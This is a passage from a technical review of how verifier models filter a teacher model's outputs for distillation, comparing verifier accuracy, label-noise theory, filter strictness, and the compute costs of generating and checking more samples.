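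Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver by having Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, then using 33 open reward models and language models to choose among them. Weaver's choice was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 68.4 percent for the model's first answer and 72.2 percent for its most common answer. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9 percent, because for some questions none of the 100 answers was correct. Weaver beat a plain average of the same verifiers' scores by 2.4 to 10.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

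Running 33 models on every answer takes a lot of computation, so the team also trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. This model kept about 98 percent of Weaver's accuracy and cut the total computation per question, including generating the answers, by 97.3 percent. The team trained it on 80 percent of the data and tested it on the other 20 percent, so it is unclear how well it would work on a new kind of task.

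A small model that imitates a large ensemble would be well suited to checking hundreds of thousands of training examples, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver only on choosing answers. Filtering is harder in one respect, because it compares scores across questions, while choosing only requires ranking a correct answer above the others to the same question. A verifier that gives low scores to every answer on a hard topic might therefore choose well but, when used as a filter, remove that topic from the training data. Weaver also did poorly on a very hard set of competition problems, where few of the answers were correct.

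### How accurate are language models as verifiers?

The illustrative rates of 90 and 20 percent are reasonable for some teacher-verifier pairs but much too optimistic for others. In *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two models judged solutions to 2,000 mathematics questions without an answer key. The solutions came from two fairly small models, which got roughly 65 percent of the questions right. The false accept rates below are calculated from the paper's reported precision, recall and accuracy.

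| Verifier | Writer of the solutions | True accept rate | False accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma3-12B | 80% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemma3-12B | 54% | 7% |

Both verifiers were strict, and the paper suggests they may have rejected some solutions with correct final answers because of minor errors in the working. These rejections count as mistakes in this table, although they could be an advantage for training data.

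Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) got very different results in *Variation in Verification* because they also tested stronger writers. They had 15 models judge each other's answers on 12 benchmarks. Most of the true accept rates were above 70 percent, but the false accept rates depended heavily on which model wrote the answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32 percent of the incorrect answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 83 percent of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend. The team compared the writers on the same problems, so differences in problem difficulty don't explain why the stronger models' mistakes were harder to spot.

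Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason in the answers. Weak models contradict themselves and make other obvious errors. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so its answer reads like a good solution.

This is a problem for distillation, where developers normally choose the strongest teacher available. Suppose that a verifier accepts 90 percent of a strong teacher's correct outputs and 83 percent of its incorrect ones. If 70 percent of the outputs were correct to begin with, filtering would raise that share only to 71.7 percent. Three such verifiers with independent errors, combined by the unanimous rule, would raise it to 74.8 percent but discard more than a quarter of the correct outputs. Combining verifiers can't make up for each one's weak ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. A strong teacher's data may still be better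 overall because the teacher makes fewer mistakes, but the filter would add little to that quality.

A stronger verifier helps in some cases. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions. On hard mathematics problems, the verifiers' accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Many verifiers work out their own solution and compare it with the one they are judging, so they may reject a correct answer when they get the problem wrong. On the hard problems, 39 percent of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

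### Choosing verifiers from other model families

A verifier that tends to solve problems the same way as the teacher is likely to accept the teacher's mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, with 37 models and nine benchmarks. They compared how models judged their own answers, answers from their own family (other sizes of Qwen3, for example) and answers from other families. Their main measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. For the illustrative verifier it would be 91.3 − 70, or 21.3 points.

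Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging answers from other model families. The models best at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. For answers from other families, the false accept rate fell slightly as the verifier improved.

The team measured similarity more directly by converting each model's solutions into vectors that represent their meaning and comparing the vectors of different models. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. This held both within and between families, so family is only a rough guide to how differently two models solve problems.

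Some of the advantage of judging other families may come from which models are paired. When a very strong model judges other families, most of the answers come from weaker models, which leave more room for improvement and, as Zhou and colleagues found, make mistakes that are easier to catch. Conversely, similarity may explain part of the 83 percent in Zhou and colleagues' results, since Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer. Neither study fully separates the two effects.

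Training Qwen models to reason increased the gain from having them judge other families' outputs, but reduced the gain from having them judge their own. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models already get most of the benefit of checking their own work while writing an answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73 percent from DeepSeek models, compared with 1 to 2 percent from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A developer who uses a reasoning model as the teacher can therefore expect little benefit from having the same model filter the data.

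Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions about facts. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but a model generally has to know a fact already to check it.

Lu and colleagues studied one verifier at a time. In a combined filter, the verifiers also need to differ from each other, though there is less evidence on this. Saad-Falcon and colleagues added up to 15 verifiers to Weaver one by one, starting with the most accurate. The combination beat the best single verifier by up to 8.5 points, but each addition helped less than the one before, which they attributed to biases the verifiers shared on hard examples.

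A developer can measure how much two verifiers' mistakes overlap by running both on a sample of outputs known to be wrong. If each verifier accepts 20 percent of the sample and their mistakes are independent, both should accept the same output about 4 percent of the time. If they do so 15 percent of the time, the second verifier is accepting mostly the same wrong outputs as the first, and the money would be better spent on a different model.

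## How strict should a filter be, in theory?

In the running example, an any-one vote keeps 84,570 outputs at 82.7 percent accuracy, and a unanimous vote keeps 51,270 at 99.5 percent. Which set would train the better student depends on how much a wrong example hurts relative to how much a right one helps, and on how much data there is.

### Unlimited data

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) gives the cleanest result. The task is to sort points into two classes, which form overlapping clouds in a high-dimensional space. A teacher labels every point and gets some wrong. A verifier with true accept rate t and false accept rate f keeps or discards each labelled point, independently of the others. The student then fits a linear classifier to the points that remain.

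As before, p is the share of the teacher's labels that are correct, so the teacher's error rate is 1 − p. Feng and colleagues proved that as the number of examples grows without limit, the student becomes as accurate as any classifier could be, provided that

1 − p < 1 / (1 + f/t)

If the teacher's error rate is above this threshold, the student gets everything backwards and its accuracy falls to zero.

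The condition rearranges to (1 − p)·f < p·t, where the left side is the share of outputs that are wrong but kept, and the right side is the share that are correct and kept. So the student succeeds if more than half of the kept labels are correct. Each wrong label cancels out a correct one, and with unlimited data even a tiny surplus of correct labels is enough. If most of the kept labels are wrong, the student learns the two classes the wrong way round, so its accuracy drops to zero rather than 50 percent.

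The illustrative verifier keeps 90 percent of correct outputs and 20 percent of incorrect ones, so its threshold is 1 / (1 + 0.2/0.9), or 0.82. A student could learn from a teacher that was wrong up to 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without a filter. Three such verifiers with independent errors raise the threshold to 0.90 if a majority must accept an output, and to 0.99 if all three must. The earlier verifier, which accepts 83 percent of a strong teacher's mistakes, has a threshold of only 0.52, hardly better than with no filter.

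Only the ratio of f to t matters here. A verifier that keeps 9 percent of the correct outputs and 2 percent of the incorrect ones has the same threshold as the illustrative verifier, although it keeps only a tenth as much data. Strictness beyond the threshold also buys nothing. The teacher in the running example is wrong 30 percent of the time, so with unlimited data it would need no filter at all. In this theory, the trade-off between label quality and dataset size exists only because data are finite. (Generating more outputs can buy back some of the lost examples, at a cost.)

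### Eigenvalues and news summaries

The proof covers only linear classifiers, so Feng and colleagues also tried two harder tasks to see whether the threshold predicted how well student models did.

In the first, a small transformer learned to predict the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix, five numbers that are easy to compute exactly by other means. The teacher had trained on 200,000 solved examples. A prediction counted as correct if its total error was under 1 percent, and 20.2 percent of the teacher's predictions were correct. Among 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was correct 60.4 percent of the time, but the one the teacher rated most likely was correct only 19.2 percent of the time, so its ratings didn't help to select correct answers.

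The team built verifiers of varying quality by keeping every correct prediction plus a random fraction of the incorrect ones. They compared these verifiers on datasets of the same size, so discarding more examples did not put a strict verifier at a disadvantage. With no verification, a student trained on 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the teacher had seen, still did worse than the teacher. A perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. Between these extremes, students improved as the threshold rose, and they overtook the teacher at a threshold of about 0.65.

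Feng and colleagues describe the threshold of 0.65 as close to the teacher's error rate, where the theory puts the turning point. The match seems very loose, since the teacher's accuracy of 20.2 percent means an error rate of about 0.80. At this threshold, the verifier lets through just over half of the wrong predictions, so only about a third of the kept ones are correct, but the students still beat their teacher.

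This is probably because a wrong eigenvalue, unlike a wrong binary label, can still be informative. More than half of the teacher's misses were within 2 percent of the truth, and small errors in different directions partly cancel out. Wrong answers also do less damage when they differ from each other. *Who Said What* (2017) reports an experiment on handwritten digits in which only 20 percent of the labels were correct and the rest were random. Training on 60,000 of these labels worked about as well as training on 1,000 clean ones. With ten possible answers, the correct one only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

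The second task was summarising news articles. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, and then had it summarise all of them. They compared three ways of selecting the best 12.5, 25 or 50 percent of its summaries:

- by how many words they shared with the professional summary, which served as a perfect verifier;
- by how predictable they were to a fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better summaries than the teacher;
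- by how predictable they were to the teacher itself.

Selecting by word overlap worked best. A student trained on the top 12.5 percent beat one trained on all the professional summaries, though the test also measured word overlap, which favours this selector. The teacher's own selections produced students that were better than the teacher. Llama-3's selections were about as good as random ones, even though it wrote better summaries.

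The threshold, which the team calculated using a similarity score between 0 and 1 in place of "correct" and "incorrect", had predicted this ranking. The team's explanation is that Llama-3's selections had little to do with which of Llama-2's summaries were good, while Llama-2 tended to pick examples that were easy to learn from. Each model only measured how likely it would have been to write the same text and didn't judge the summaries, so the result doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that models gain least from judging their own answers. It does show that a developer should measure a verifier's accept rates on the teacher's actual output before trusting the verifier, which requires reference answers for at least a sample.

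### What a wrong label costs

When data are finite, wrong labels slow learning even if they are in the minority. To see by how much, suppose there are two possible labels and each example's label is wrong at random with probability e. The student chooses between candidate rules by checking how often each disagrees with the labels.

A rule that is truly wrong on a share r of examples will disagree with the noisy labels on a share

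r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = e + r(1 − 2e)

The first term counts the rule's mistakes on correctly labelled examples, and the second counts its correct answers on wrongly labelled ones. A better rule still has a lower disagreement rate. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives this as the reason learning from randomly mislabelled data works at all. But the gap between two rules' disagreement rates is only 1 − 2e times the gap between their true error rates. If 30 percent of labels are wrong, two rules with true error rates of 10 and 20 percent will disagree with the labels 34 and 38 percent of the time, so a 10-point gap becomes a 4-point gap.

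Random variation in a measured percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap 2.5 times smaller takes 2.5² = 6.25 times as many. In general, n labels with error rate e are worth about

n(1 − 2e)²

clean ones. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, derive the same rule in another way and trace it back to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. A cleverer learning method can't avoid the penalty in general, since *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor that applies even to learners with quantum computers.

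The rule makes strong assumptions: that there are only two labels, that every example is equally likely to have the wrong one, and that the errors are independent. Applying it to a filter also assumes that the kept examples are as varied as the originals. Real filters violate this last assumption because they discard hard problems more often than easy ones.

### Which filter wins

If the running example were a task with two labels, the filtered datasets would have the following values under the rule. The middle column is for the original teacher, and the outer columns are for a worse teacher and a better one. The verifiers make independent errors.

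| Filter | Teacher 50% correct | Teacher 70% correct | Teacher 95% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16,000 | 81,000 |
| Any-one | 8,800 | 36,100 | 87,800 |
| One verifier | 22,300 | 47,100 | 82,500 |
| Majority | 35,000 | 59,200 | 90,800 |
| Unanimous | 35,300 | 50,300 | 69,100 |

For the original teacher, the majority filter produces a better dataset than the unanimous filter, even though the unanimous filter lets through almost no wrong labels. The majority filter keeps more correct outputs, and their benefit outweighs the harm from the extra wrong ones. Any of these filters is far better than none.

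The best level of strictness depends on the teacher's accuracy. When the teacher is right half the time, the unanimous and majority filters perform almost equally well, and with a less accurate teacher the unanimous filter performs better. When the teacher is right 95 percent of the time, the unanimous filter is worse than no filter, because it discards 25,745 correct outputs to remove 4,960 wrong ones.

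Shared errors further weaken the case for unanimity. If the three verifiers give identical verdicts on half of the outputs, as in the earlier example, then with the original teacher the majority filter's data are worth 53,000 clean labels and the unanimous filter's data are worth 48,300, barely more than a single verifier's.

The rule also implies a cutoff for adding examples. A dataset's value is (correct − wrong)² / (correct + wrong). If Q is the label quality of the data already kept, adding a small batch raises this value only if the share of correct examples in the batch is above (1 + 2Q)/4. For nearly clean data, the cutoff is about 75 percent, so a developer who can estimate each output's chance of being correct should keep those above that level. This means keeping outputs that two of the three verifiers accept, which are 85.5 percent correct, and discarding those that only one accepts,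 which are 14.1 percent correct.

### If wrong outputs do less harm

The rule treats a wrong label as evidence for the opposite of the truth. This overstates the harm of wrong labels in tasks with many possible answers, where wrong outputs may not favor any particular wrong answer.

*Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pareek, Oh and Du, 2025) analyses a case like this. Contrastive learning trains a model to recognise which items belong together, such as images and their captions. In the paper's mathematical model, some pairs match and the rest are random combinations, which add noise without favouring any wrong conclusion. The paper shows that the error without a filter is proportional to 1/(η√n), where n is the number of pairs and η is the share that match. Training on n unfiltered pairs therefore gives about the same error as training on nη²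 matching pairs.

Wrong outputs could do even less harm than that. Subramanyam and colleagues trained small language models on 100 million to 10 billion tokens of web text, after replacing half the tokens with random ones in up to 50 percent of the samples. They fitted a formula for how the loss depends on the amount of data and the share of clean samples. The fitted exponent for data quality was 0.40, which they compared with the exponent of about 2 that theory predicts for wrong labels. But by their own derivation, the fitted number also includes the exponent for dataset size, which was also about 0.40. Dividing one by the other gives about 1.0, so a dataset with half its samples corrupted was about as useful as a clean one half its size, and the corrupted samples had little effect either way. The same calculation for a translation task, where the team blanked out tokens, gives about 0.7,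 which suggests that the damaged samples were still slightly useful.

The next table values the filters for the original teacher under each of these three assumptions.

| Filter | Wrong outputs mislead | Wrong outputs add noise | Wrong outputs have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,000 | 49,000 | 70,000 |
| Any-one | 36,100 | 57,800 | 69,900 |
| One verifier | 47,100 | 57,500 | 63,000 |
| Majority | 59,200 | 65,100 | 68,000 |
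| Unanimous | 50,300 | 50,800 | 51,000 |

If wrong outputs only add noise, the majority filter is still the best, but the unanimous one is barely better than no filter, and the cutoff for keeping an output falls from about 75 to about 50 percent. If wrong outputs have no effect, every filter wastes data. Because the teacher and the verifiers are the same in all three columns, much of the disagreement over strictness could come from how much harm wrong outputs do, which experiments on real students would have to measure.

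### A measured curve

In a simulation with 10,000 artificial pairs, 30 percent of which matched, Pareek and colleagues also measured how the error changes with the filter's strictness. They trained a teacher on half of the pairs, used it to score the other half, and trained a student on the pairs with the highest scores. Because the pairs were artificial, the results illustrate the theory but are not evidence about real images and captions.

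| Share of pairs kept | Student's error (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 28.8 ± 4.0 |
| 10% | 11.8 ± 1.2 |
| 20% | 9.9 ± 1.4 |
| 30% | 9.1 ± 1.2 |
| 40% | 9.0 ± 1.1 |
| 50% | 8.7 ± 1.1 |
| 100% | 16.5 ± 2.0 |

The error was lowest when keeping 50 percent and higher at both ends, as a trade-off between quality and quantity predicts. But the differences between 30 and 50 percent are well within the noise, and the team tested nothing between 50 and 100 percent, so the true minimum could be in that range. Of the fractions tested, only 1 percent gave a higher error than keeping everything.

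The curve follows from a formula similar to the rule for binary labels. The error is inversely proportional to the product of the kept pairs' average quality score and the square root of their number. A stricter cutoff raises the average score but leaves fewer pairs.

Keeping half of the pairs worked well even though only 30 percent matched, so at least two fifths of the kept pairs were mismatched. This can work because some items paired at random happen to be similar, and Pareek and colleagues show that these pairs can teach the student nearly as much as true matches. For real data, they cite DataComp, an earlier benchmark where training on a selected 30 percent of image-caption pairs beat training on all of them.

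### Teachers repeat their mistakes

These calculations assume that errors are random. When a real teacher model gets a type of problem wrong, it tends to make the same mistake each time, so more examples will only reinforce that mistake in the student.

The condition for success therefore has to hold for each type of problem separately. Suppose a teacher is right 95 percent of the time on most topics but only 15 percent of the time on one. The illustrative verifier would raise label quality on that topic to 44 percent. If the wrong answers agree with each other, the student will learn the wrong answer there, however good the average label quality is. The verifier is also likely to be less accurate on such a topic.

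*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) develops a theory of errors of this kind. It treats the truth, the teacher and the verifier each as a linear rule, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The teacher's error rate rises with the angle between its arrow and the true one, reaching 30 percent at 54 degrees. The verifier keeps an example when its own rule gives the same label as the teacher's.

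With unlimited data and no filter, a student in this setting copies the teacher's rule exactly and is wrong 30 percent of the time, whereas it would learn perfectly if the teacher's errors met the conditions of the theorem for random errors. With a filter, the student's rule ends up halfway between the teacher's and the verifier's. If the verifier's rule is wrong 10 percent of the time and its arrow is off in a direction unrelated to the teacher's error, it accepts 92 percent of the teacher's correct labels and 15 percent of the incorrect ones, so 93.6 percent of the kept labels are correct. The student is still wrong 16.3 percent of the time, which is much better than the teacher but worse than the verifier, and more data does not reduce this error.

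The student does so much worse than its labels because the filter discards the 31 percent of examples on which the teacher and the verifier disagree. This leaves the student with no labels in the region where the two rules differ.

Systematic errors may also explain an odd result in a simulation by Feng and colleagues, in which students trained with a fairly weak verifier did best with around 10,000 examples and got worse with more. A small dataset may be enough for students to learn what the verifier gets right, while with a larger one they also learn the verifier's bias.

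Dohmatob and colleagues then tested when a smaller dataset is better by simulating strong and weak teachers with small and large datasets. They compared keeping only the hardest examples with keeping a random selection. In three of the four combinations, students did best with all of the data. Discarding most examples and keeping the hard ones helped only when the teacher was strong and the dataset was large. This filter selected examples by difficulty, so the result doesn't support keeping wrong answers. In an experiment on ImageNet images, keeping easy examples worked better when the labelling model had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

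Dohmatob and colleagues see the same pattern in published results for language models. On the 2024 AIME competition, a model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples scored 56.7 percent, while one trained on the full pool of 59,000 scored 53.3 percent. But on the hardest AIME questions, scores rose from 28.4 percent with 1,000 examples to 52.1 percent with 10,000 and 64.9 percent with a million. They suggest that the original model could already solve most ordinary questions and needed only a little further training, but had to learn the hard ones from scratch. The comparison draws on several papers with different datasets, so other explanations are possible.

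Language models generate answers as well as classify them, which also complicates the theory. Fine-tuning trains a student to match the distribution of its training data, so a student that learns perfectly and then samples its answers will be wrong about as often as its data. Label quality then limits the student even when data are unlimited, and a stricter filter continues to help. A student that always gives its most likely answer can avoid this limit if the correct answer is the most common one.

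The simple rule, n(1 − 2e)², fails badly on the GPT-3 common-sense data from West and colleagues. By this formula, the unfiltered data are equivalent to 2.1 million clean examples, the data left by the second cutoff to 3.0 million, and the data left by the strictest cutoff to 2.2 million. The strictest filter should therefore have been hardly better than none, but it produced clearly the best student. Assuming that errors do less harm makes the prediction even worse. Either the student had more data than it needed, or it was imitating the errors in its training data.

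If errors are systematic, it matters more which examples a filter keeps than how many. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a linear model whose training labels are correct for half of the possible inputs and slightly off for the other half. Training on everything, or on a random subset, leaves an error that doesn't vanish as the data grow, even after fine-tuning on a few trusted examples. Using those trusted examples to choose the best subset of the training data removes the error completely. The proof relies on a search through every possible subset, which nobody could run in practice.

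Driss and colleagues' practical method gives each training example a weight and adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance on a few thousand trusted examples. On a set of 155,577 human judgements about chatbot answers, its test loss was 0.578, against 0.619 for the best method that only kept or dropped examples. In the running example, where errors are random, weighting outputs by how many verifiers accept them would be worth only about 2 percent more than the majority filter. Driss and colleagues probably saw a larger gain because their weights also favoured examples relevant to the test, which no estimate of correctness would capture.

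## Can generating more outputs pay for a stricter filter?

The calculations so far started with 100,000 outputs and let the filter reduce that number. A developer who can query the teacher again may instead choose a final dataset size and generate outputs until enough pass. Rejected outputs then add to the generation and filtering required instead of shrinking the dataset. If a filter's yield is a, keeping N examples takes N/a generations on average, each of which must also be filtered.

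The next table shows this calculation for the running example, assuming the verifiers err independently. Checking stops once the remaining verifiers can't change the outcome, so the unanimous filter drops an output at the first rejection.

| To keep 100,000 examples | Generations | Checks | Wrong examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| One verifier | 144,900 | 144,900 | 8,700 |
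| Majority | 140,500 | 312,300 | 4,400 |
| Unanimous | 195,000 | 442,600 | 500 |

Requiring three verifiers to accept each example instead of one removes about 8,200 wrong examples without shrinking the dataset, but it takes 35 percent more generations and three times as many checks. Total compute rises by half if a check uses a tenth as much compute as a generation, and more than doubles if it uses the same amount.

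The compute needed for each check therefore matters greatly. A program that compares final answers uses almost none, while a language model that reasons at length before its verdict can use as much as the teacher did. Suppose the total compute for generating and checking is fixed, and wrong labels do as much harm as the two-label rule assumes. The majority filter then beats a single verifier only if a check uses less than about 27 percent as much compute as generating an output. For the unanimous filter, the limit is about 6 percent.

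Training the student also takes compute, so the extra generation matters less when the student is larger. Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured the electricity used at each stage when a 32-billion-parameter teacher wrote fairly short answers for smaller students. Generation took 10.6 kWh, and training took 5.35 kWh for a student with 1 billion parameters, 16.6 kWh for 7 billion and 28.65 kWh for 13 billion. They used no filter. At the yields in the table, generating enough outputs to have the same amount of data after filtering would take 15.4 kWh with one verifier and 20.7 kWh with the unanimous filter, not counting the verification itself. The 5.3 kWh difference between the two filters is about as much as training the smallest student takes, but less than a fifth of what the largest takes.

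A developer who trains several students on the same data can divide the cost of generation among them. But *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary answers, which makes them more expensive to generate.

### More candidates and stricter checks

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) varied both the number of outputs per question and the strictness of the filter. They had Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, write and judge its own solutions without a larger teacher, then trained it on the ones it accepted. They took the questions from OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning data, and discarded the answers that came with them.

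Each solution went through three checks. In the first, the model read only the solution, guessed the question, and compared its guess with the real one. In the second, it looked for errors of fact or logic, and in the third, it judged whether the solution was complete and correct. The researchers ran all three checks one, three or five times, and a solution had to pass every check every time. One round takes four calls to the model, so generating eight solutions and checking each for five rounds takes up to 168 calls per question, 160 of them for checking. The 53,125 mathematics questions could therefore take up to 8.9 million calls.

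If several solutions to a question passed, only the first went into the training data. The table shows how much the trained model improved on the original, in percentage points, averaged over two tests in each subject.

| Outputs per question | Rounds of checks | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0 | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | +3.2 | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| 1 | 3 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +4.1 |
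| 1 | 5 | +1.5 | +2.6 | +4.0 |
| 4 | 1 | +3.2 | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 3 | +4.4 | +6.6 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 5 | +3.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| 8 | 1 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
| 8 | 3 | +4.1 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| 8 | 5 | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |

Training on unfiltered data made the model worse at code but better at mathematics and science. When the model wrote only one solution per question, the strictest filter did worse than no filter in mathematics and science, presumably because too few questions had a solution that passed. With eight solutions per question, the same filter gave the best results in mathematics and code and the second-best in science. This is what we'd expect if generating more solutions can make up for the data a stricter filter removes.

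Code is an exception. One solution with three rounds of checks did about as well as eight solutions with five rounds, and took 13 calls per question instead of up to 168.

The +8.4 in mathematics also looks too good. Going from three rounds to five with eight solutions raised the score on the 2026 AIME from 61.0 to 69.3 percent, but the average gain on four other mathematics tests, which the researchers used to choose between versions of each model, rose only from 4.5 to 5.0 points. On those tests, a single solution with one round of checks gained 4.4 points and unfiltered data gained 3.8. The AIME is a small test and the table reflects one training run per setting, so the true benefit of all that extra compute is probably nearer to one point than to six. (The paper's headline figure of 16.7 points adds the gains on two tests together.)

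Lee and Liang also tried a simpler filter that checked five times whether the solution was correct. It gained 4.9 points in mathematics, compared with 8.4 for the three-part filter. That fits the earlier argument for using checks for different faults, but the three-part filter used up to four times as many calls, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

However, the developer has to do all this only once. When the researchers skipped the training and ran the same procedure on each test problem instead, the model scored slightly lower than the trained model did with a single call.

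### What an extra sample is worth

Lee and Liang got a worse model when they trained on every accepted solution instead of only the first for each question, even though this gave them more data. The gain in mathematics fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points, and the gain on the four other tests fell from 5.0 to 2.7. They suggest that the additional solutions were repetitive, overrepresented questions with many accepted solutions, or were of lower quality.

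The earlier example of an easy and a hard problem, with success rates of 90 and 10 percent, shows how the repetition comes about. Going from 8 attempts to 16 on each adds 8 correct solutions on average, but 7.2 of them are for the easy problem, which already had plenty. The other 0.8 are more useful, since they raise the chance of having at least one correct solution to the hard problem from 57 to 81 percent. (For a problem the teacher can never solve, extra attempts add nothing.)

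Several solutions to one problem also tend to teach similar things. Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of overlap: if the information in any two of k samples has correlation r, together they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, eight solutions are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2. A developer who replaces discarded examples with new solutions to the same problems can restore the size of the dataset and still have less information than before.

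Extra attempts also give a learned verifier more chances to make a mistake. If the teacher always gets a problem wrong, the illustrative verifier has a 20 percent chance of letting a wrong solution into the data after one attempt and an 83 percent chance after eight. The unanimous filter reduces the chance after eight attempts to 6 percent, provided the verifiers' errors are independent. Drawing more candidates therefore calls for a stricter filter. There are hints of this in the table above, where going from one solution to four with only one round of checks lowered the results in science and code.

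A developer can also make the samples more informative. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) compares ordinary repeated sampling with two methods designed to produce different solutions, all with the same sampling budget. After training on its own ordinary samples, a small model solved 5.8 percent of a collection of hard coding problems within 64 tries. After training on the two varied sets, it solved 20.1 and 22.8 percent. Using samples from a much larger teacher improved the result for ordinary sampling (13.4 percent) but worsened it for the varied methods (17.8 and 17.7 percent). How a developer draws four samples can therefore matter more than which model they come from, although the larger teacher did better in some of the comparisons.

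### Repeating good data or admitting worse data

If a developer can't generate more outputs or has run out of problems, a strict filter leaves a small dataset. Training for a fixed number of steps then repeats each example more often.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Bosch Center for AI, studies this trade-off for models that match images with captions. These models learn from web data rather than a teacher's outputs, so the results apply only loosely here. The researchers started with 128 million image-caption pairs and applied a popular filter that keeps about 10 percent. When models trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filtered data was used ten times over and gave scores 7.5 points higher than the unfiltered data, averaged over 18 tests. The lead shrank with longer training, and beyond about 450 million examples,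 or 35 passes over the filtered pairs, the unfiltered data gave better results.

The paper models the error after n examples as

error = a·nᵇ + d

where d is the error that no amount of this data can remove. The exponent b is negative, and the further it is below zero, the faster the model learns from the data. The researchers assume that repetition weakens it at a steady rate, so after k repetitions b has shrunk to

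b · (½)^(k/τ)

and the data lose half their usefulness every τ repetitions. High-quality data start with a better exponent, but a strict filter makes the model repeat them sooner. When the team tried several cutoffs, keeping the best 10 to 20 percent worked best for the shortest training runs, and keeping 40 percent worked best for the longest. The right strictness thus depends on how long the developer plans to train.

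Repetition is common in distillation as well. Lee and Liang trained Qwen3-4B for 4,000 steps with 64 sequences per step. If every sequence held one example, a full run covered 256,000 examples. Because they kept at most one solution per question, that would be at least five passes over the mathematics data and at least 28 over the code data. The strictest filter would have raised these numbers further. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly teacher-written solutions become less useful when repeated this often.

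The alternative to repeating good examples is to let in worse ones. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranked a teacher's solutions by quality and trained students on the best 10 percent, the best 20 percent, and so on up to the full set. The verifier used unusually little compute. Each solution was fed to Qwen3-1.7B, and simple classifiers were trained on the model's internal activations to predict the scores that a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, had given, so no model had to be asked for a verdict. The classifiers judged five qualities, including logic and factual accuracy, and typically needed fewer than 100 examples for each score. Students trained on the classifiers' rankings did about as well as those trained on DeepSeek-V3's, and both usually beat students trained on a random selection.

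The students improved with the first examples, got worse as lower-quality ones were added, and improved again as the dataset approached full size. Li and colleagues conclude that quality matters most when data are scarce and that quantity matters more as the dataset grows.

The two-label rule can produce the same curve, even though it treats each wrong example as harmful. Suppose the best 20,000 of 100,000 outputs are all correct and 70 percent of the rest are. The first 20,000 are worth 20,000 clean labels. Adding 10,000 of the others lowers the value to 19,200, because the harm from 3,000 wrong labels outweighs the benefit of 7,000 right ones. By 45,000 outputs the value is back to 20,000, and the full set is worth 27,000. The value recovers because additional wrong labels do less harm once the data already contain errors, while the right ones keep adding value.

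A developer who tightens the filter step by step and stops when the student gets worse could therefore choose the wrong level of strictness. Testing the full dataset too is safer. However, the dip in this example is small, and the one Li and colleagues observed may be partly due to noise or longer training on larger sets.

*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) reports that adding a large model's synthetic examples to a better dataset helped only a little, because the noisy examples diluted the good ones. Instead of mixing the two, the paper proposes training on the synthetic data first and finishing with the better data.

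### Is a strong teacher worth the money?

A stronger teacher gets more answers right, so more of its outputs pass the filter. Part of its advantage may therefore come from the larger dataset the student trains on.

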